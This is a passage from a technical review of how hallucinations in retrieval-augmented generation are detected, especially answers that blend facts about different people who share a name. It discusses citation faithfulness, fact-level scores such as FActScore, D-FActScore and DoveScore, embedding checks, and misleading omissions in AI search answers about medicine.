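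*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead traces where each part of an answer came from. The method works backwards through the network and divides the credit for each output token among the earlier tokens. It then adds arrows to a graph, from each influential piece of the passages or of the answer so far to the later piece of the answer that depends on it. Finally, a small language model takes each piece of the answer together with its sources and classifies whether the sources support it.

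Hu and colleagues observed that hallucinated pieces depended more on the model's own earlier text and less on the passages. This pattern wouldn't reveal the rowing chemist, but the graph might, since it could show arrows from both women's passages to one sentence. The final check would still have to distinguish the two women. If it were given "Anna Berg, chemist" and "Anna Berg, rower" side by side, it could make the same mistake as the original model.

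Hu and colleagues report better overall performance than earlier methods on RAGTruth and on Dolly-15k, a set of questions that GPT-4 labeled. Their method flags a whole answer when the share of unsupported pieces exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 20%, an answer with one false sentence in ten would pass, even if the method had correctly identified that sentence.

Attention weights offer a way to trace sources with less computation. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use them in *From Attribution to Abstention* to check summaries of medical conversations and radiology reports. For each word of a summary, they average the weights over all attention heads and layers, add them up for each source sentence, and take the highest total. They then combine these totals over each summary sentence to get its *groundedness score*. A low score means that attention was spread thinly, with no source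 sentence receiving much of it.

If the score is the average of the totals and every word of the rowing sentence has a total of 0.6, the groundedness score is 0.6 whether all the words point to the same passage or half point to the chemist's and half to the rower's. The score therefore can't detect this kind of blend. But the method also lists the source sentences behind each summary sentence, and that list would include sentences from both passages. A reviewer could use it to find summary sentences that draw on more than one source, although many of those would be correct.

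For hallucinations in general, the score had an AUC of 0.77 with HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model with extra medical training, and 0.59 with the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to the medical training, but they didn't compare HuatuoGPT with the general model it was made from. The claim about specialised models and drug trials has the same weakness.

Withholding the least grounded 20% of HuatuoGPT's output raised the share of faithful content from 61.7% to 72.6%. If these figures refer to sentences, the filter removes about 16 unfaithful and 4 faithful sentences out of every 100. That is good precision, but about 22 of the remaining 80 sentences are still unfaithful, so a doctor couldn't treat a sentence that passes the filter as checked.

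### What a citation shows about the source

Many RAG systems cite their passages, which could help readers separate blended sources if the citations showed where each fact came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) explain why citations may not show this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. It is *faithful* only if the document also influenced what the model wrote. For example, if a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that happens to agree, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

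Researchers tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to cite documents. They had it answer real questions from Google users, then took a short phrase it had cited and added it to another document. In one case, they added the name "Carl Weathers" to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When they asked again who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered correctly and cited the Nixon text along with two others.

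| Document that received the phrase | Cases with the same statement | Cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant but previously uncited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Previously cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

These results are good evidence that matching words can lead a model to cite a document. Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is more than the experiment shows. The 57% is the share of cases in one condition where the model cited a document that the researchers had altered, not the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers. The Carl Weathers answer had three citations, and the other two may well have been faithful.

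Still, the low rate for random documents and the much higher rates for relevant ones matter for blends. A passage about a namesake contains the right name and is usually on a related topic, so a model could easily cite it wrongly.

In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss looked for the citation mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, each once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same structure. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation instead of ending the sentence.

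The decision began with matching names. In the first layer, the model processed "Uganda" in the document in a way that later marked "Uganda" in the question as supported by the document. The question was worded identically in both runs, but changing the activation at that second "Uganda" could switch the citation on or off. Components in the middle layers added further evidence, and disrupting a single attention head there could remove more than 60% of the effect. Later layers combined the evidence and raised the probability of the opening bracket.

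The model's internal representation of the answer wasn't among the most decisive factors in whether it cited a document. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a separate shortcut, running alongside the process that produces the answer, may determine whether the model cites. They add that they didn't map how the model produced the answer, so the two processes could still overlap. They also studied only one fairly small model, and their main experiment tested whether it cites a single document, not which of several it cites.

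Strengthening the identified components of the mechanism restored over 90% of missing citations on simple questions. On 6,808 questions that required several documents, it raised the share of cases in which the model cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

If the model relies on matching names, a question about "Anna Berg" would match the passages about the chemist and the rower equally well. The model could cite both, and the false sentence would look well supported. *FACTUM* (Dassen et al., 2026) treats wrong citations as a separate problem and tries to detect them from a model's internal signals. It targets statements that cite the wrong source, which can themselves be true. In a blend, every citation can be right for its own fact while the sentence as a whole is false.

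### When a familiar name prevents a refusal

Some internal features indicate whether a model recognises a name. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find them in Gemma 2, a family of models from Google. Some features were active for films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could recall facts about, and others were active for unfamiliar ones. Strengthening the "known" features made the model invent facts about unfamiliar names that it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Strengthening the "unknown" features made it decline questions about familiar names.

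Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default when someone asks the model a factual question, but features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It says it doesn't know when asked about the invented name Michael Batkin, but makes up a sport if researchers artificially activate the features for familiar names.

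The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. The researchers suggest that recognising Karpathy's name suppressed the model's refusal, even though it didn't recall a specific paper of his. The answer falsely attributes a real paper to a real person, like the NeurIPS reference that credited DeepFM to Kingma and Ba.

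This failure could be more common when two people share a name. If the rower Anna Berg is famous and the chemist Anna Berg is obscure, a question about the chemist might activate the features for a familiar name and suppress a refusal the model should have given. The model might then fill the gap with facts about the rower. A developer could try to prevent this by having the model check for these features before it answers, but the check would have to depend on more than the name. Adding "the chemist" to the question may or may not change the features, and nobody seems to have tested this.

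## Can checking an answer against its sources catch a blend?

Checking an answer against its sources catches a blend only if the check tests whether the facts belong together. The usual method tests each fact on its own, so it can give the sentence about the rowing chemist a perfect score. Some newer methods test whether the facts are about the same person or whether the events happened in the stated order, but the main experiments on these methods used models from 2023 and 2024.

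### How fact-by-fact checking works

A language model first splits the answer into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. For each fact, a search program finds relevant passages in a trusted source, and a verifier decides whether they support it. The verifier can be an *entailment model*, a classifier trained to judge whether one text implies another, or a general language model. One prompt in *CLATTER* (2025), for instance, instructs a language model to label each piece as supported by the document, contradicted by it or neutral.

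Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) turned this procedure into a widely used score, *FActScore*. For an answer y with a list of atomic facts A, checked against a source C, it is

FS(y) = (1/|A|) · Σ 1[a is supported by C]

The sum runs over the facts a in the list, and the bracket equals 1 if the fact is supported and 0 otherwise. A model's score is the average over the questions it answers, so a refusal doesn't lower it.

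Checking small units is useful because a sentence can be partly right. In the study, about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Annotators checked biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, at a cost of $4 per biography. They found support for 42.5% of the units from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. ChatGPT's share fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

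The automatic version is much cheaper, and Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%. This is the difference between a model's estimated and true average score, not the share of facts that the program judged wrongly, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A program that labelled facts at random would estimate 50% for every model, which is only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT. The reported error rate also comes from choosing the best version of the program for each model. One version was within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT but 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. The method is therefore better suited to ranking models than to deciding whether a particular answer is safe to publish.

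### Four true facts about nobody

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the score: there is no debate over whether a source supports a fact, all facts count equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. The last assumption fails if the checker treats two passages about different women called Anna Berg as a single source.

| Atomic fact | Chemist's passage | Rower's passage | Either passage |
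|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg was a chemist. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anna Berg was born in Oslo. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anna Berg was born in 1931. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anna Berg won a national rowing title. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4/4 |

FActScore gives 4/4 if the source contains both passages, but 3/4 if it contains only the chemist's passage. So it misses the blend because it allows different facts to be supported by passages about different people.

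Chiang closes this gap with *D-FActScore*. The checker first groups the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to concern one individual. It then links each group to the person in the source who best matches it, and verifies the whole group against that person's page only:

D-FS(y) = (1/|A|) · Σᵢ Σ 1[a is supported by Cᵢ]

The inner sum runs over the facts in group i, and Cᵢ is the page of the person linked to that group. A reader would think that all four facts about Anna Berg concern one woman, so they form a single group. The chemist's page supports three of them, and the rower's page supports one. The checker links the group to the chemist, so the answer scores 3/4.

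An answer that describes a chemist and, separately, a rower of the same name would form two groups and score 4/4. This is an advantage over a rule that would flag the answer just for using more than one source.

A blend can still score the same as an answer with a minor error, since an answer about the chemist with one wrong date would also get 3/4. Because the checker picks the person who supports the most facts, an even mixture of two people scores at least 50% if each fact is true of one of them. D-FActScore also doesn't check whom the user asked about. If the user had asked about the rower, the answer would still score 3/4, even though three of its four facts would be about the wrong woman.

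A developer can get more information by calculating both FActScore and D-FActScore. Chiang interprets the gap between them as a model's tendency to mix people up. One biography of John Hemming, an explorer who wrote about the Incas, wrongly included the schooling and physics degree of two namesakes. The biography scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

### What happened with 500 ambiguous names

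That biography comes from *AmbigBio*, a set of 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. On average, 4.6 people share each name. For each name, a retriever fetched five 100-word passages, which covered about 2.2 people with that name. Five models had to write a biography using only these passages and cite them.

The passages kept their titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models could have told many of the people apart. Llama 2 13B still wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the swimmer's birth year with the death year of a Dick Hanley from American football.

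Annotators examined 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The gap between FActScore and D-FActScore was 8.7 percentage points for Tulu and 16.4 for Llama. Llama beat Tulu on FActScore but lost to it on D-FActScore, because it copied sentences from the passages accurately without distinguishing between the people they described. A developer choosing by FActScore would have picked the model that mixed up different people more often.

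Part of each gap may instead arise because FActScore accepted support from any Wikipedia page, whereas D-FActScore accepted only the linked person's page. A true fact that appears only on another page therefore lowers the D-FActScore. Min and colleagues found such a fact: a man's work for *Românul* is mentioned on the page for *Românul* but not on his own. Facts like this could explain why ChatGPT lost 6.2 points even though its biographies described almost as many people as they drew on.

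The automatic version of D-FActScore uses GPT-3.5 to split and group the facts and ChatGPT to verify them. It ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators, and its scores for individual biographies had a correlation of 0.75 with theirs. But its scores were up to 8 points too high. For Llama, its gap between the two scores was only 8.9 points, about half of what the annotators found.

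The verifier is a more likely cause than the grouping step. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the verifier, it erred mostly by accepting facts that the source didn't support. The grouping step is probably not the cause, because the program's average count of the people in a biography was within 0.1 of the annotators' count for every model.

Chiang also ran the automatic version on all 500 names. According to the paper's abstract, four open models had D-FActScores more than 10% below their FActScores, but in this larger test the gaps were only 2.3 to 8.6 points with the main prompt. The true gaps may be larger, because the program was lenient with Llama. With the same prompt, replacing Llama 2 13B with the 70B version raised D-FActScore by less than half a point.

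Adding worked examples with ambiguous names to the prompt didn't consistently help either. The answer in each example covered only one of the people who shared the name. The examples that helped GPT-4 in the AmbigDocs experiment showed how to tell several entities apart. Examples may need to show this to be useful, but that is only a guess because the two experiments used different models.

The five models are a March 2023 version of ChatGPT and four open models from the same year, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the flaw in FActScore doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer.

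### Why citations don't solve the problem

*Citation recall* is the share of an answer's sentences that have at least one citation and are fully supported by the passages they cite. It has the same flaw as FActScore. Suppose a chemist and a rower are both named Anna Berg, and an answer reads, "Anna Berg was a chemist. She won a national rowing title in 1984." If the first sentence cites a passage about the chemist and the second cites one about the rower, citation recall is 100%.

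Chiang makes this argument but couldn't demonstrate it with AmbigBio because the models cited too poorly, with citation recall between 55% and 73%. Citations were an even worse guide in the older PerplexityAI biographies, where Min and colleagues found them on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones. Cited sentences were therefore about as likely to be supported as uncited ones.

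### Checking larger pieces

A checker could compare the whole sentence, without splitting it, with one passage at a time. It should then flag the statement that a chemist born in Oslo in 1931 won a rowing title, because neither passage supports all of it. But it would also flag the valid answer that the chemist was born in Norway's capital, since supporting that takes two passages. And it would miss the blend if the model spread it over two sentences, as in the example with citations.

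Another option is to keep small facts but add enough context to each one. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes several successors to FActScore that do this. Two of them, Molecular Facts and DnDScore, focus on identifying the right entity in as few words as possible. "Anna Berg won a national rowing title" might become "The chemist Anna Berg won a national rowing title", which the rower's passage doesn't support. This would catch the blend without any grouping, as long as the program adds "chemist" and the verifier doesn't ignore it.

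TriQua represents a simple fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches any time, place or other condition the fact needs as a qualifier. For example, "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" becomes a core statement about the population, with qualifiers for the year and the exclusion. TriQua counts the core and each qualifier separately, so an answer with the wrong year can still get partial credit.

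TriQua's scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91 on 157 ChatGPT biographies. However, the program searched only the person's own Wikipedia article, so a namesake's page could not support any fact. If given passages about both women, TriQua could well miss the blend. Under its rules, a general property of a person should be a separate fact unless it directly modifies the statement. Being a chemist doesn't modify winning a rowing title, so the program would check the two separately.

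### True events in a false order

An answer can also combine facts about a single person into a false story. Suppose a laboratory dismissed Anna Berg, and she then criticised its director in a newspaper. If an answer puts the criticism first, a reader will probably think the dismissal was a punishment. Both events happened, and both concern the same woman, so FActScore and D-FActScore would give the answer a perfect score.

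Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) present *MontageLie*, a benchmark of such stories, in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, along with the longer source texts. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new story from the shuffled events, one at a time, and was told that each event happened after the text so far.

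The researchers measured the shuffling as the share of event pairs in the wrong order. The easiest version reverses 80–90% of the pairs, and the hardest reverses 5–15%, which for ten events means 3 to 6 of the 45 pairs. Two annotators checked 200 of the false stories. At every level of difficulty, at least 96% had a different meaning from the original summary, and at least 98% kept its events intact.

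The table shows how well several checkers separated true summaries from false stories. The figures are ROC AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Checker | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore (checks each sentence) | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini judging the whole text | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore did no better than chance, as expected from its definition. Unlike FActScore, the whole-text judge had access to the order of events, but its task was hard because the source texts averaged 4,200 words.

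Zheng and colleagues also rewrote the true summaries with devices such as flashbacks and found that the checkers gave the rewrites scores similar to the originals. They take this as evidence that the checkers are robust, but a checker that gives nearly everything a similar score would pass the same test, and most of these checkers could hardly distinguish true stories from false ones.

*DoveScore* is the alternative that the researchers propose. It separates facts about events from descriptive facts, such as a person's profession, and verifies both kinds. A language model then puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the answer. The score is

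DoveScore = α · S_E · S_EO + (1 − α) · S_D

Here α is the share of facts that are events, S_E the share of events that are correct, and S_D the share of descriptive facts that are correct. S_EO is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Suppose an answer has five events and five descriptive facts, all correct, but 2 of the 10 event pairs are in the wrong order. Then S_EO is 0.8, and the score is 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9.

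According to the abstract, DoveScore beats existing fine-grained methods by over 8%. That comparison leaves out the simple whole-text judge, which also used GPT-4o-mini and scored only one point lower on average. At the hardest level, where only a few pairs are reversed, the judge did slightly better. The penalty for so few reversals is small enough that a single mistake by the sorting model can outweigh it. The researchers also tried nine open models as whole-text judges, including Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, but none had a higher average than GPT-4o-mini.

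DoveScore wouldn't catch the blend that produced the rowing chemist, because each fact has a source and the events are in the correct order, with her birth in 1931 and the title in 1984. A check would need to cover both identity and order, and it would still miss some false connections. Chiang gives an absurd example, the claim that Tokyo has 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. TriQua allows qualifiers for cause and sequence, so it could record such a connection as something to verify. MontageLie would be a suitable test of whether it does so reliably.

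### Does a blend look too much like its sources?

The checks that need the least compute turn the answer and each passage into vectors and measure how close the vectors are, without examining individual facts. They assume that a faithful answer lies close to its sources, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) explains. We should expect a blend to lie close to its sources too, because it also takes its names and most of its words from them.

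Small errors barely change a sentence's vector. In an example from *RAGShield* (2026), changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500 produces a sentence whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with the original, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) studies a related weakness in systems that match text to images. It adds one false detail to a correct description of part of a picture, so the true and false versions share most of their words.

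In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) set several detectors to catch about 95% of errors and counted how many faithful answers they flagged by mistake. The main detector combined vector similarity, an entailment model and a comparison of individual words.

| Test data | Errors caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| HaluEval | 95% | 100% |
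| RAGTruth | 95% | 88% |
| WikiBio | 97% | 50% |

On HaluEval, the detector was no better than chance, since a program that flagged 95% of all answers at random would also flag about 95% of both the errors and the faithful answers. The detector worked perfectly only on swapped answers, which are the least like a blend because they come from a different question. The WikiBio figure is weak evidence because 92% of the 238 texts contained errors, leaving only about 19 faithful ones.

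Sinha's results don't quite support the conclusion that "semantic" methods in general can't detect realistic errors. A combination of two entailment models flagged 57% of the faithful HaluEval answers, which is far too many for practical use but much better than 100%. It's also misleading to call the HaluEval errors real. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, points out that ChatGPT was instructed to write them, and that such text can carry traces of the instruction.

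Marín got better results on HaluEval by treating an answer as suspicious if its vector is closer to the question than to the source. This method reached an average AUC of 0.805 across five embedding models. That AUC still allows many false alarms, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. If the scores for correct and false answers follow two equally wide bell curves, a detector with this AUC that catches 95% of the errors will also flag about two thirds of the correct answers (our calculation).

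Even the better measure is unlikely to catch blends. Marín argues that vectors can't separate a wrong answer from a right one if both use the same names, vocabulary and sentence structure. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are equally natural replies to a question about Australia's capital. Marín presents this as a working hypothesis, without a formal proof. The rowing chemist fits Marín's description well, but neither study tested blends separately.

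A language model acting as judge did better in Sinha's experiment. GPT-4o-mini read the document and the answer, then labelled the answer "faithful" or "hallucination". It wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful answers, but it caught just 67% of the errors. At those rates, if 500 of 10,000 answers contained an error, it would catch 335 of them, miss 165 and wrongly flag 665 faithful answers. Someone would still have to read all 1,000 flagged answers, about two thirds of which would be faithful.

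### What a benchmark average can hide

A high score on a general benchmark doesn't guarantee that a checker can detect blends. Zheng and colleagues note that existing benchmarks, including the large collection LLM-AggreFact, mostly cover claims that the source contradicts or doesn't support. A checker can do well on these by looking for facts that are missing from the source, but this method misses blends because all their facts are in the source.

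For example, Marín cites an AUC of 0.87 for AlignScore on more conventional errors, but it reached only 0.57 on MontageLie. Rare errors also have little effect on an average. If 3% of the errors in a benchmark were blends, a checker that missed every one could still catch 97% of all errors. To show how well a checker catches blends, a benchmark would have to label them and report the results on them separately.

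RAGTruth and another benchmark, FaithBench, contain errors that models made during ordinary tasks, but Marín points out that they don't pair each false answer with a controlled correct version. MontageLie provides such pairs, but its errors are artificial. A benchmark that paired real blends with corrected versions would have both advantages. Annotators could create these pairs from AmbigBio by rewriting each merged biography as separate descriptions of the people in it.

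### Accurate answers that still mislead

An answer can also pass a fact check perfectly and still mislead because of what it leaves out. Both scores measure precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct, so neither penalizes omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that correctly says she lost her place in the line of succession but omits how she regained it and became queen.

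Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, studied such omissions in Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. Their 178 main queries included 13 medical conditions whose existence is disputed. Every answer mentioned the dispute when the query was just the condition's name, but only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did when the query asked for its symptoms. The answers apparently carried over the question's assumption that the condition was real.

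They also asked about complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave any figures on how often complications occur. A patient could therefore read an accurate list of frightening outcomes without learning that most are rare.

Other answers repeated a true statement but left out the context that limited it. One said that many patients choose to have both breasts removed for personal reasons, such as avoiding a return of cancer. According to the cited page, the operation offers no preventive benefit over less invasive surgery, except for patients with particular genetic mutations. Another answer called a rise from 10.3% to 11.6% "significant". In the source, the word meant statistically significant, but most readers would take it to mean large.

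In these cases, the misleading impression comes from one source with something missing, so they aren't blends. But Wong and colleagues also report that the systems sometimes answered searches about trans men with information about trans patients who were assigned male at birth, even after defining the term correctly. Such an answer could pass a fact-by-fact check, because the information is true of the other group.

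The study measured what the answers omitted, but no patients took part, so it doesn't show what patients believed after reading them. GPT-4o did most of the labelling, and the researchers spot-checked the labels. They discuss the objection that a person who asks about complications may already know the benefits and want a direct answer. That objection is reasonable when the person asking is an expert, but it's a poor reason to leave out that a condition may not exist.

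Measuring completeness is difficult because someone has to decide what an answer should contain. According to Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, SAFE, a successor to FActScore, sets a target number of facts and lowers the score of answers that fall short. A long list of complications would easily reach that target, so a better check would test for a particular fact, such as how often each complication occurs. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) applies a similar idea to news, with a benchmark that compares a story's short preview with the full article to find previews that mislead by omission.

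### What each check needs and costs

| Check | What it needs | Blends it can miss | Known costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | A trusted source and a verifier | Facts about people with the same name | $4 per biography by hand |
| D-FActScore | A source sorted by person | True events in a false order | $2 per paragraph by hand |
| DoveScore | A source with a clear order of events | Confused people, if the order is plausible | Several model calls per text |
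| Whole-answer judge | A capable language model | Subtle changes of order, perhaps others | About $0.10 per 1,000 answers |
| Vector similarity | A vector for each text | Probably most blends | Very little computing |

The price for the whole-answer judge is Sinha's estimate for GPT-4o-mini. A ChatGPT biography in the FActScore study contained about 35 facts. At the same price per call, checking each fact separately would cost about $3.50 for 1,000 biographies, compared with $4,000 for human annotators (arithmetic). Cost is therefore not a good reason to avoid the more detailed checks unless a system answers enormous numbers of questions. Delay may also be a reason to avoid them in systems that have to respond instantly.

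Sorting sources by person is a harder problem. Wikipedia has already done it, with a separate page for each Dick Hanley, but on the open web a checker would first have to work out which pages concern the same person. Chiang gives the example of a doctoral student with a LinkedIn profile and several pages listing papers under the same name. The checker would have to link the profile to the right list, perhaps through the student's own website. For Ashley MacIsaac, it would have had to separate articles about the fiddler from those about a convicted man with the same surname. A checker that confused two people would repeat the error it was meant to catch. It could reject any passage with too little detail to identify a person, but it would then sometimes discard good evidence. The clinical check for wrong-drug evidence would face the same trade-off if a developer adapted it to people.

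Some developers may want to save money by filtering answers before a language model checks them. Sinha suggests using vector similarity to select the suspicious ones. This could work for answers that stray far from their sources, but a blend would probably pass the filter and never reach the language model.
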